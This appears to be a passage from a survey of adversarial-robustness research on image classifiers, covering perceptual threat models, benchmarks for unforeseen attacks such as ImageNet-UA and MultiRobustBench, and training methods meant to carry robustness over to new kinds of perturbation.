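In 2025, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure that uses neither a neural network nor human similarity judgements. It measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards a different class. A direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and b(x, u) is the distance to the point where the label first changes. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

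d(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / b(x, u) ]

The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u. Dividing by b gives this movement as a fraction of the distance to the label change. Any perturbation that changes the correct label scores at least 1, so a limit just below 1 never requires a classifier to ignore a real change of object. Norm balls can require this, as in the earlier example of the goldfinch that became a pineapple.

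Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so the practical version uses the directions from x to 50 training images from each of the other classes. For each direction, it estimates b as half the distance from x to that image.

In a two-pixel example, the image is x = (0.2, 0.5), and two training images from other classes are A = (0.8, 0.5) and B = (0.2, 0.9). A is 0.6 from x, so b is 0.3 in the direction of A. B is 0.4 from x, so b is 0.2 in the direction of B.

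| Perturbation | Towards A | Towards B | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0) | 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.15) | 0 | 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (−0.15, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first three perturbations have the same size under every ℓp norm, but the measure separates them. The fourth turns x into A.

The measure is also easy to compute with. Each unsafe direction excludes everything beyond a flat boundary, so the allowed perturbations form a convex set, whereas an LPIPS ball has no such simple shape. Scaling down a perturbation that is too large always brings it back into the set.

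The same example shows that the set includes perceptible perturbations. Making both pixels black moves the image away from A and B, so its projected displacement is zero. This can also happen with real photographs. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the method uses at most 49,950 directions, but a colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so some perturbations are perpendicular to every direction and have zero projected displacement however strong they are.

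Muthukumar and colleagues want their threat model to include changes that preserve the label, whether or not people can see them. They measured 150 corruptions, 30 kinds at five strengths each, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A single limit on projected displacement could include most of the corruptions while excluding changes from one class to another. A limit on DreamSim could do the same, but no ℓ∞ limit could. In one example, four changes to a photograph of rose hips had the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255, but their projected displacements were 0.38 for altered colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change to another class. A projected displacement limit of 1 would exclude the class change, but also the blur, which preserves the label.

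Muthukumar and colleagues also intersected this threat model with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255 and tested six robust ImageNet classifiers. The best one's accuracy rose from 25% under ℓ∞ noise alone to 32% under the intersection, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. They interpret the increase as a sign that the intersection removes unsafe perturbations. But they ran AutoAttack inside the ℓ∞ ball and then projected the finished images onto the intersection. In the previous section, clipping a finished ℓ1 attack in a similar way removed most of its success. They acknowledge that attacks adapted to their threat model would often lower the accuracies, so some of the increase may come from a weaker attack.

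## Imperceptible perturbations that remain uncovered

Any threat model built from known kinds of change may leave out changes that nobody has thought of. Researchers look for such omissions by testing a trained network on attacks that were kept out of its training. A low score shows that the defence does not cope with unfamiliar changes. Showing that the threat model also leaves part of S(x) uncovered requires an altered image that lies outside t(x) and that people cannot tell from the original.

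It can be hard to tell whether an image lies outside t(x). For example, a flow field can produce a slight blur in a greyscale picture, even though blurring looks like a different kind of change. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels, which lies between the darkest and the brightest of them. If a pixel may take its value from any point up to one pixel away, at least one of those points has exactly the blurred value. In a colour photograph, the red, green and blue values would all have to match at the same point, which seldom happens.

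### Testing on held-out attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test called ImageNet-UA. Defenders may train on ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise or anything else except the six test attacks. These are ℓ1 noise, elastic distortion, changes to JPEG coefficients, Gabor noise, and artificial fog and snow. For each attack, a network's score is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this attack achieves)

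If a network's six accuracies add up to 150% and the specially trained networks' add up to 300%, the network scores 50. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, an ordinary network scored 14.0, the best network trained on ℓ∞ noise scored 42.3, and the best one trained on ℓ2 noise scored 50.7. Training on the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 noise and raised the score only to 50.9. Training on more kinds of attack may therefore add little protection against attacks not used in training.

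Stronger training on one type of perturbation can reduce robustness to others. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training limit from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a drop that testing only on ℓ∞ noise would have missed.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper, which kept its title. They wrote 18 new attacks, adapted an older one, and chose eight of the 19 for the main test. An attacker controls a limited set of numbers, such as the brightness of each artificial snowflake, and uses PGD to find the most harmful values. A standard network's average accuracy against the eight attacks was 55.2% with random values and 1.6% with optimised values.

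| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 | Average accuracy under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 (large), no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

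The last two are newer networks trained on much more data. Both beat the adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the eight attacks, although ConvNeXt-V2 has no measurable resistance to ℓ∞ noise. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to norm-bounded noise and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

DINOv2's true average accuracy on the eight held-out attacks could be well below 27.7%, because those attacks use PGD, which evidently misses many perturbations that fool DINOv2. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell from 15.3% to zero, while that of the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ noise fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

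### Visible test attacks

Most of the ImageNet-UA attacks are easy to see at the strengths used. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture. Glitch turns the picture grey, divides it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. Wood adds a pattern of concentric rings. Failures on these attacks show that robustness does not generalise, but they are not evidence of a gap in the coverage of imperceptible perturbations.

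The researchers did not try to make the changes invisible, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest versions are perceptible. They chose each attack's range of strengths by its effect on networks trained to resist it, stopping when accuracy fell below 25% or the pictures began to confuse people. Kaufmann and colleagues had groups of four people name the object in each picture. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of altered ones, though only 80.2% for Glitch. This shows that the pictures mostly kept their labels, but not whether people could see the changes.

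Weak versions of some attacks might still belong to S(x). A few faint snowflakes in a photograph of a gravel path could easily go unnoticed. To find out, researchers would have to show people the original and altered pictures side by side and weaken the attack until viewers could no longer tell them apart.

### Sixteen defences and 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic distortion, two kinds of JPEG change and an attack limited by LPIPS distance. No defence had trained on more than a small part of this list. As in ImageNet-UA, the score compares a network's accuracy with that of a network trained directly on the same attack, so 100 means the two are equally accurate.

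The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. The best worst-case score, which counts only the attack on which a network does worst by this comparison, was 3.30. Dai and colleagues point out that every defence did worse than random guessing in the worst case. A program that labelled every CIFAR-10 picture a cat would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, about three times the best in the benchmark.

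Defences performed worst against spatial changes. The highest score any defence achieved, averaged over the 20 strengths, was 38.48 against elastic distortion and 50.35 against StAdv. Each score came from a different network, and neither network was among the top three overall. In a separate experiment, longer training on LPIPS-limited changes raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to elastic distortion declined.

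This list is closer to S(x) than the ImageNet-UA list, since people often miss weak versions of these changes. But Dai and colleagues call the attacks imperceptible without testing whether viewers notice them. The same-or-different study by Laidlaw and colleagues found that people often notice ℓ∞ noise and ReColorAdv at their usual limits. A worst-case score can come from any of the 180 settings, including ones that people would notice, so 3.30 does not measure robustness to imperceptible changes.

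### Noise hidden in textured regions

Strong noise in a textured area is one change that the usual combinations leave out. Suppose an attacker may add noise of up to 8 levels and use flow to shift each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels. Flow only averages values already in the picture, so it cannot make a pixel brighter than every pixel within two pixels of it, and noise can add at most 8 levels to that. Whichever step comes first, the attacker therefore cannot produce a copy of a gravel path image in which a pixel is 20 levels brighter than everything that close to it in the original. A colour function could brighten the pixel further, but it would also brighten every other pixel of that colour by the same amount.

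The evidence that people miss such changes comes from general research on vision. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, cite earlier findings that people are less sensitive to changes in textured regions than to changes along edges, and that noise is harder to notice where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot. They turn this into a sensitivity value for each pixel:

sensitivity = 1 / (√v + λ)

Here v is the variation between neighbouring pixels, measured horizontally and vertically, whichever is smaller, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Beside an upright fence post, the picture varies a lot horizontally but little vertically, so the edge gets a high sensitivity. Gravel varies in both directions, so it gets a low sensitivity.

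Dutta and Zhang estimate how visible a change is by multiplying the change at each pixel by that pixel's sensitivity and taking the average. If v is 0.04 in the gravel and 0.0004 in the sky, √v is 0.2 and 0.02. If we ignore λ, a change in the gravel can be ten times as large as one in the sky and have the same estimated visibility. This resembles the masking threshold for sound.

By definition, noise and flow with these limits exclude some strong texture noise. The findings on vision make it very likely that people would miss some of this excluded noise, but do not establish that noise of 20 levels is invisible on a particular gravel path.

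### Nearly invisible patches

An adversarial patch changes one region of a picture, usually with no limit on how much each pixel may change. Most patches look like bright stickers, and many defences look for a conspicuous region. Dutta and Zhang designed patches that blend in. Their method chooses a region that matters to the classifier but where people are less sensitive to changes. It then adjusts the existing pixels, penalising visible changes with the sensitivity formula and largely preserving each pixel's hue.

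The patches covered 14% of each photograph and made four standard ImageNet networks classify at least 99.1% of the photographs as "toaster". Between 78.6% and 100% of the attacks still worked against six defences designed to find or remove patches. None of the four networks was adversarially trained, so these results do not show how a network trained on noise and flow together would perform.

Dutta and Zhang showed 20 pairs of pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each pair had an original beside an altered copy. Ten copies had one of the new patches, and the other ten had a comparison patch, in which ℓ∞ noise of up to 16/255 filled the region. People could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked altered. They picked out 4.2% of the new patches and 94.5% of the comparison patches.

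This is good evidence that people miss these patches, since the participants knew what to look for and could compare each copy with its original. The detection rate is also close to the 4.1% false-alarm rate in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, although the tasks differed. But the test included only ten pictures with the new patches. It also had no pairs of clean pictures, so its own false-alarm rate is unknown. The comparison patches were obvious, which may have led people to judge pictures with fainter changes to be clean.

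It is less certain that the patches lie outside the usual threat models. A patch that changes no value by more than 8 levels is inside the ordinary ℓ∞ ball. Dutta and Zhang argue that their attack needs large changes, and they concede that it can leave single pixels unnaturally bright or dark beside their neighbours. However, they compare the attacks by success rate and by similarity measures such as LPIPS and SSIM, none of which gives the largest change to a pixel. Measuring the largest change in each of the ten pictures from the viewer test would show how many fall outside a norm ball.

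### Changes in a generative model's latent space

Some attacks search the latent code of a generative model, such as the generator in Wong and Kolter's learned threat model. The latent code is the set of numbers that control the picture. Changing it might move a lamp slightly to the left, which would shift every highlight and shadow in the room. Noise, flow and colour functions have no setting for the lamp's position, so a combination of them could easily miss the resulting image.

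A very small change to the code usually changes each pixel very little, so the new picture stays inside the ordinary noise ball. A large change is visible, as *SCOOTER* found for its three attacks based on diffusion models. An uncovered imperceptible change would have to fall between the two, large enough to move the picture outside the noise ball but small enough that it still looks the same as the original. Such changes probably exist, but proving it would require testing viewers on pictures in that range.

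Latent codes are also hard to use as the basis for a threat model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that attacks based on generative models are often unstable and hard to bound, because limiting the code does not limit the picture by a known amount. They therefore built their own attacks without generative models. In the earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues described one generative-model attack as weak and suitable only for simple images. Generative models have improved greatly since then, but a better generator does not by itself provide a limit that matches what people notice.

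### Making robustness carry over to new changes

Instead of trying to list every change, a defender can train a network so that robustness to known changes extends to unknown ones. In 2022, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, gave conditions under which this works. They call the threat model used in training the source, S, and the attacker's real threat model the target, T, which contains the source and more. (S alone here means the source, while S(x) still means the imperceptible set.)

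Let h(x) be the features that a network calculates from an image, which in their main experiments are its scores for each label. The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = average over images x of [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ over all x₁ and x₂ in N(x) ]

This is the furthest apart that two allowed copies of the same image can push the features. Dai and colleagues prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ c · V(h, T)

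where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under the target and the source. The constant c limits how fast the loss can rise as the features change. If the features of any two copies in T differ by at most 2, and the loss rises by at most 0.5 per unit, then moving from the source to the target raises the loss by at most 1.

A defender who does not know T cannot calculate V(h, T). The second part of the theory therefore assumes that an expansion function s exists, with

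V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every network under consideration. The function must increase steadily from zero, so reducing variation over the source also reduces the limit on variation over the target.

The result depends on this assumption, which can fail. If the source contains only brightness changes and the target adds changes of hue, a network could ignore brightness and still react strongly to hue. Its variation would then be zero over the source and large over the target, and no expansion function could cover it. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists when the source is a norm ball, the target adds another norm ball, and the features are a linear function of the pixels. The features must also not be far more sensitive in some directions than in others. A norm ball extends in every direction, so such features cannot stay nearly constant over one ball and change greatly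 over another of similar size.

For neural networks, the support is only experimental. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each source and found the smallest linear function that fitted all of them. The slope was 1.14 when the source was ℓ2 noise of 0.5 and the target doubled that radius. It rose to 16.12 when the target instead added ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, which makes the guarantee far weaker. They did not fit such a function for spatial or colour changes, and they say the bounds can be quite loose.

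Variation regularisation applies the theory by adding λ times the source variation to the adversarial training loss. The table shows CIFAR-10 results. Union accuracy in the first two rows covers the training noise, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv. In the last two rows, it covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise at the usual limits, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

| Training | Clean accuracy, without and with the penalty | Union accuracy, without and with the penalty |
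|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 82.8% → 72.9% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| Perceptual training, LPIPS limit 0.5 | 86.6% → 85.1% | 2.1% → 24.9% |
| Perceptual training, LPIPS limit 1 | 71.6% → 72.5% | 27.8% → 28.8% |

Most of the gain comes from higher accuracy under StAdv. In the third row, it rose from 5.8% to 44.9%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. The penalty also raised accuracy from 2.2% to 29.7% under LPA, the perceptual attack that had defeated most perceptually trained networks.

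Results on the two benchmarks support the method but also show its limits. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, it raised the average accuracy of perceptual training from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. In *MultiRobustBench*, a network trained this way has the best worst-case score, but that score, 3.30, is worse than that of a classifier that labels every image a cat.

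### Updating a network as new attacks appear

A defender can also accept that some attacks will be unforeseen and prepare to respond quickly. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a network on the attacks known at first, then fine-tune it whenever a new one appears. Their formal goal allows a higher loss for a fixed period after each new attack is discovered, after which the network must again resist every known attack.

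A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 noise was 69.7% accurate under that noise, but only 45.5% after fine-tuning on StAdv. Penalising the largest distance between the network's scores for an original image and for an altered copy reduces this forgetting. With the penalty, accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell only from 69.8% to 62.2% after the same fine-tuning. Apart from sampling error, the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is provably at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, even if neither attack's threat model contains the other. Variation regularisation compares two altered copies instead of an altered copy and the original.

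The main experiment introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ noise and ReColorAdv one after another. The table shows results after the last update. The training time for each fine-tuned network is the sum of the times reported for each stage.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy on all four attacks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 90.5% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
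| Fine-tune on one known attack per batch, favouring the most harmful | 86.6% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Fine-tune on the worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Train from scratch on the worst of all four | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

The penalty helps both methods it was paired with here. But fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image, without the penalty, took about the same total time and reached a slightly higher union accuracy. The regularised method has higher clean accuracy and faster updates. Its last update took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5, which matters when a deployed system is already under attack.

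The network had much of its final robustness before any update. After training only on ℓ2 noise with the penalty, its union accuracy was 31.3% on all four attacks, including three it had not been trained on. The first update, for StAdv, cut this to 15.3%, but after all the updates it was 34.9%.

Robustness to a longer list of attacks remained low. Dai and colleagues tested networks trained on ℓ2 noise against 12 attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. The penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%, but union accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%. Many of these attacks are visible, so the union figure does not measure robustness on S(x). On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than updating an existing network. An update also cannot start until someone has discovered the new attack, so continual training closes gaps sooner but does not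 find them.

### Learning without a description of the set

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser and colleagues, 2021) studies how to learn a robust classifier without knowing t(x). As Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal explain, the paper's guarantees assume that the learner can query the unknown attacker through an oracle during training. An oracle answers questions about a set without revealing its definition. For example, the learner might submit its current classifier and a photograph, and the oracle would return a copy from that set that the classifier gets wrong, if there is one. Variation regularisation instead gives the learner only a weaker attacker to train against.

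An oracle would remove the need to write S(x) down, but nobody has one for the imperceptible set. People can judge whether an altered copy looks the same as the original, but they cannot search millions of copies for one that fools a classifier. An attack program could propose copies and let viewers reject those with visible changes. This would deal with containment, but the program would still propose only the kinds of change its designers built into it.
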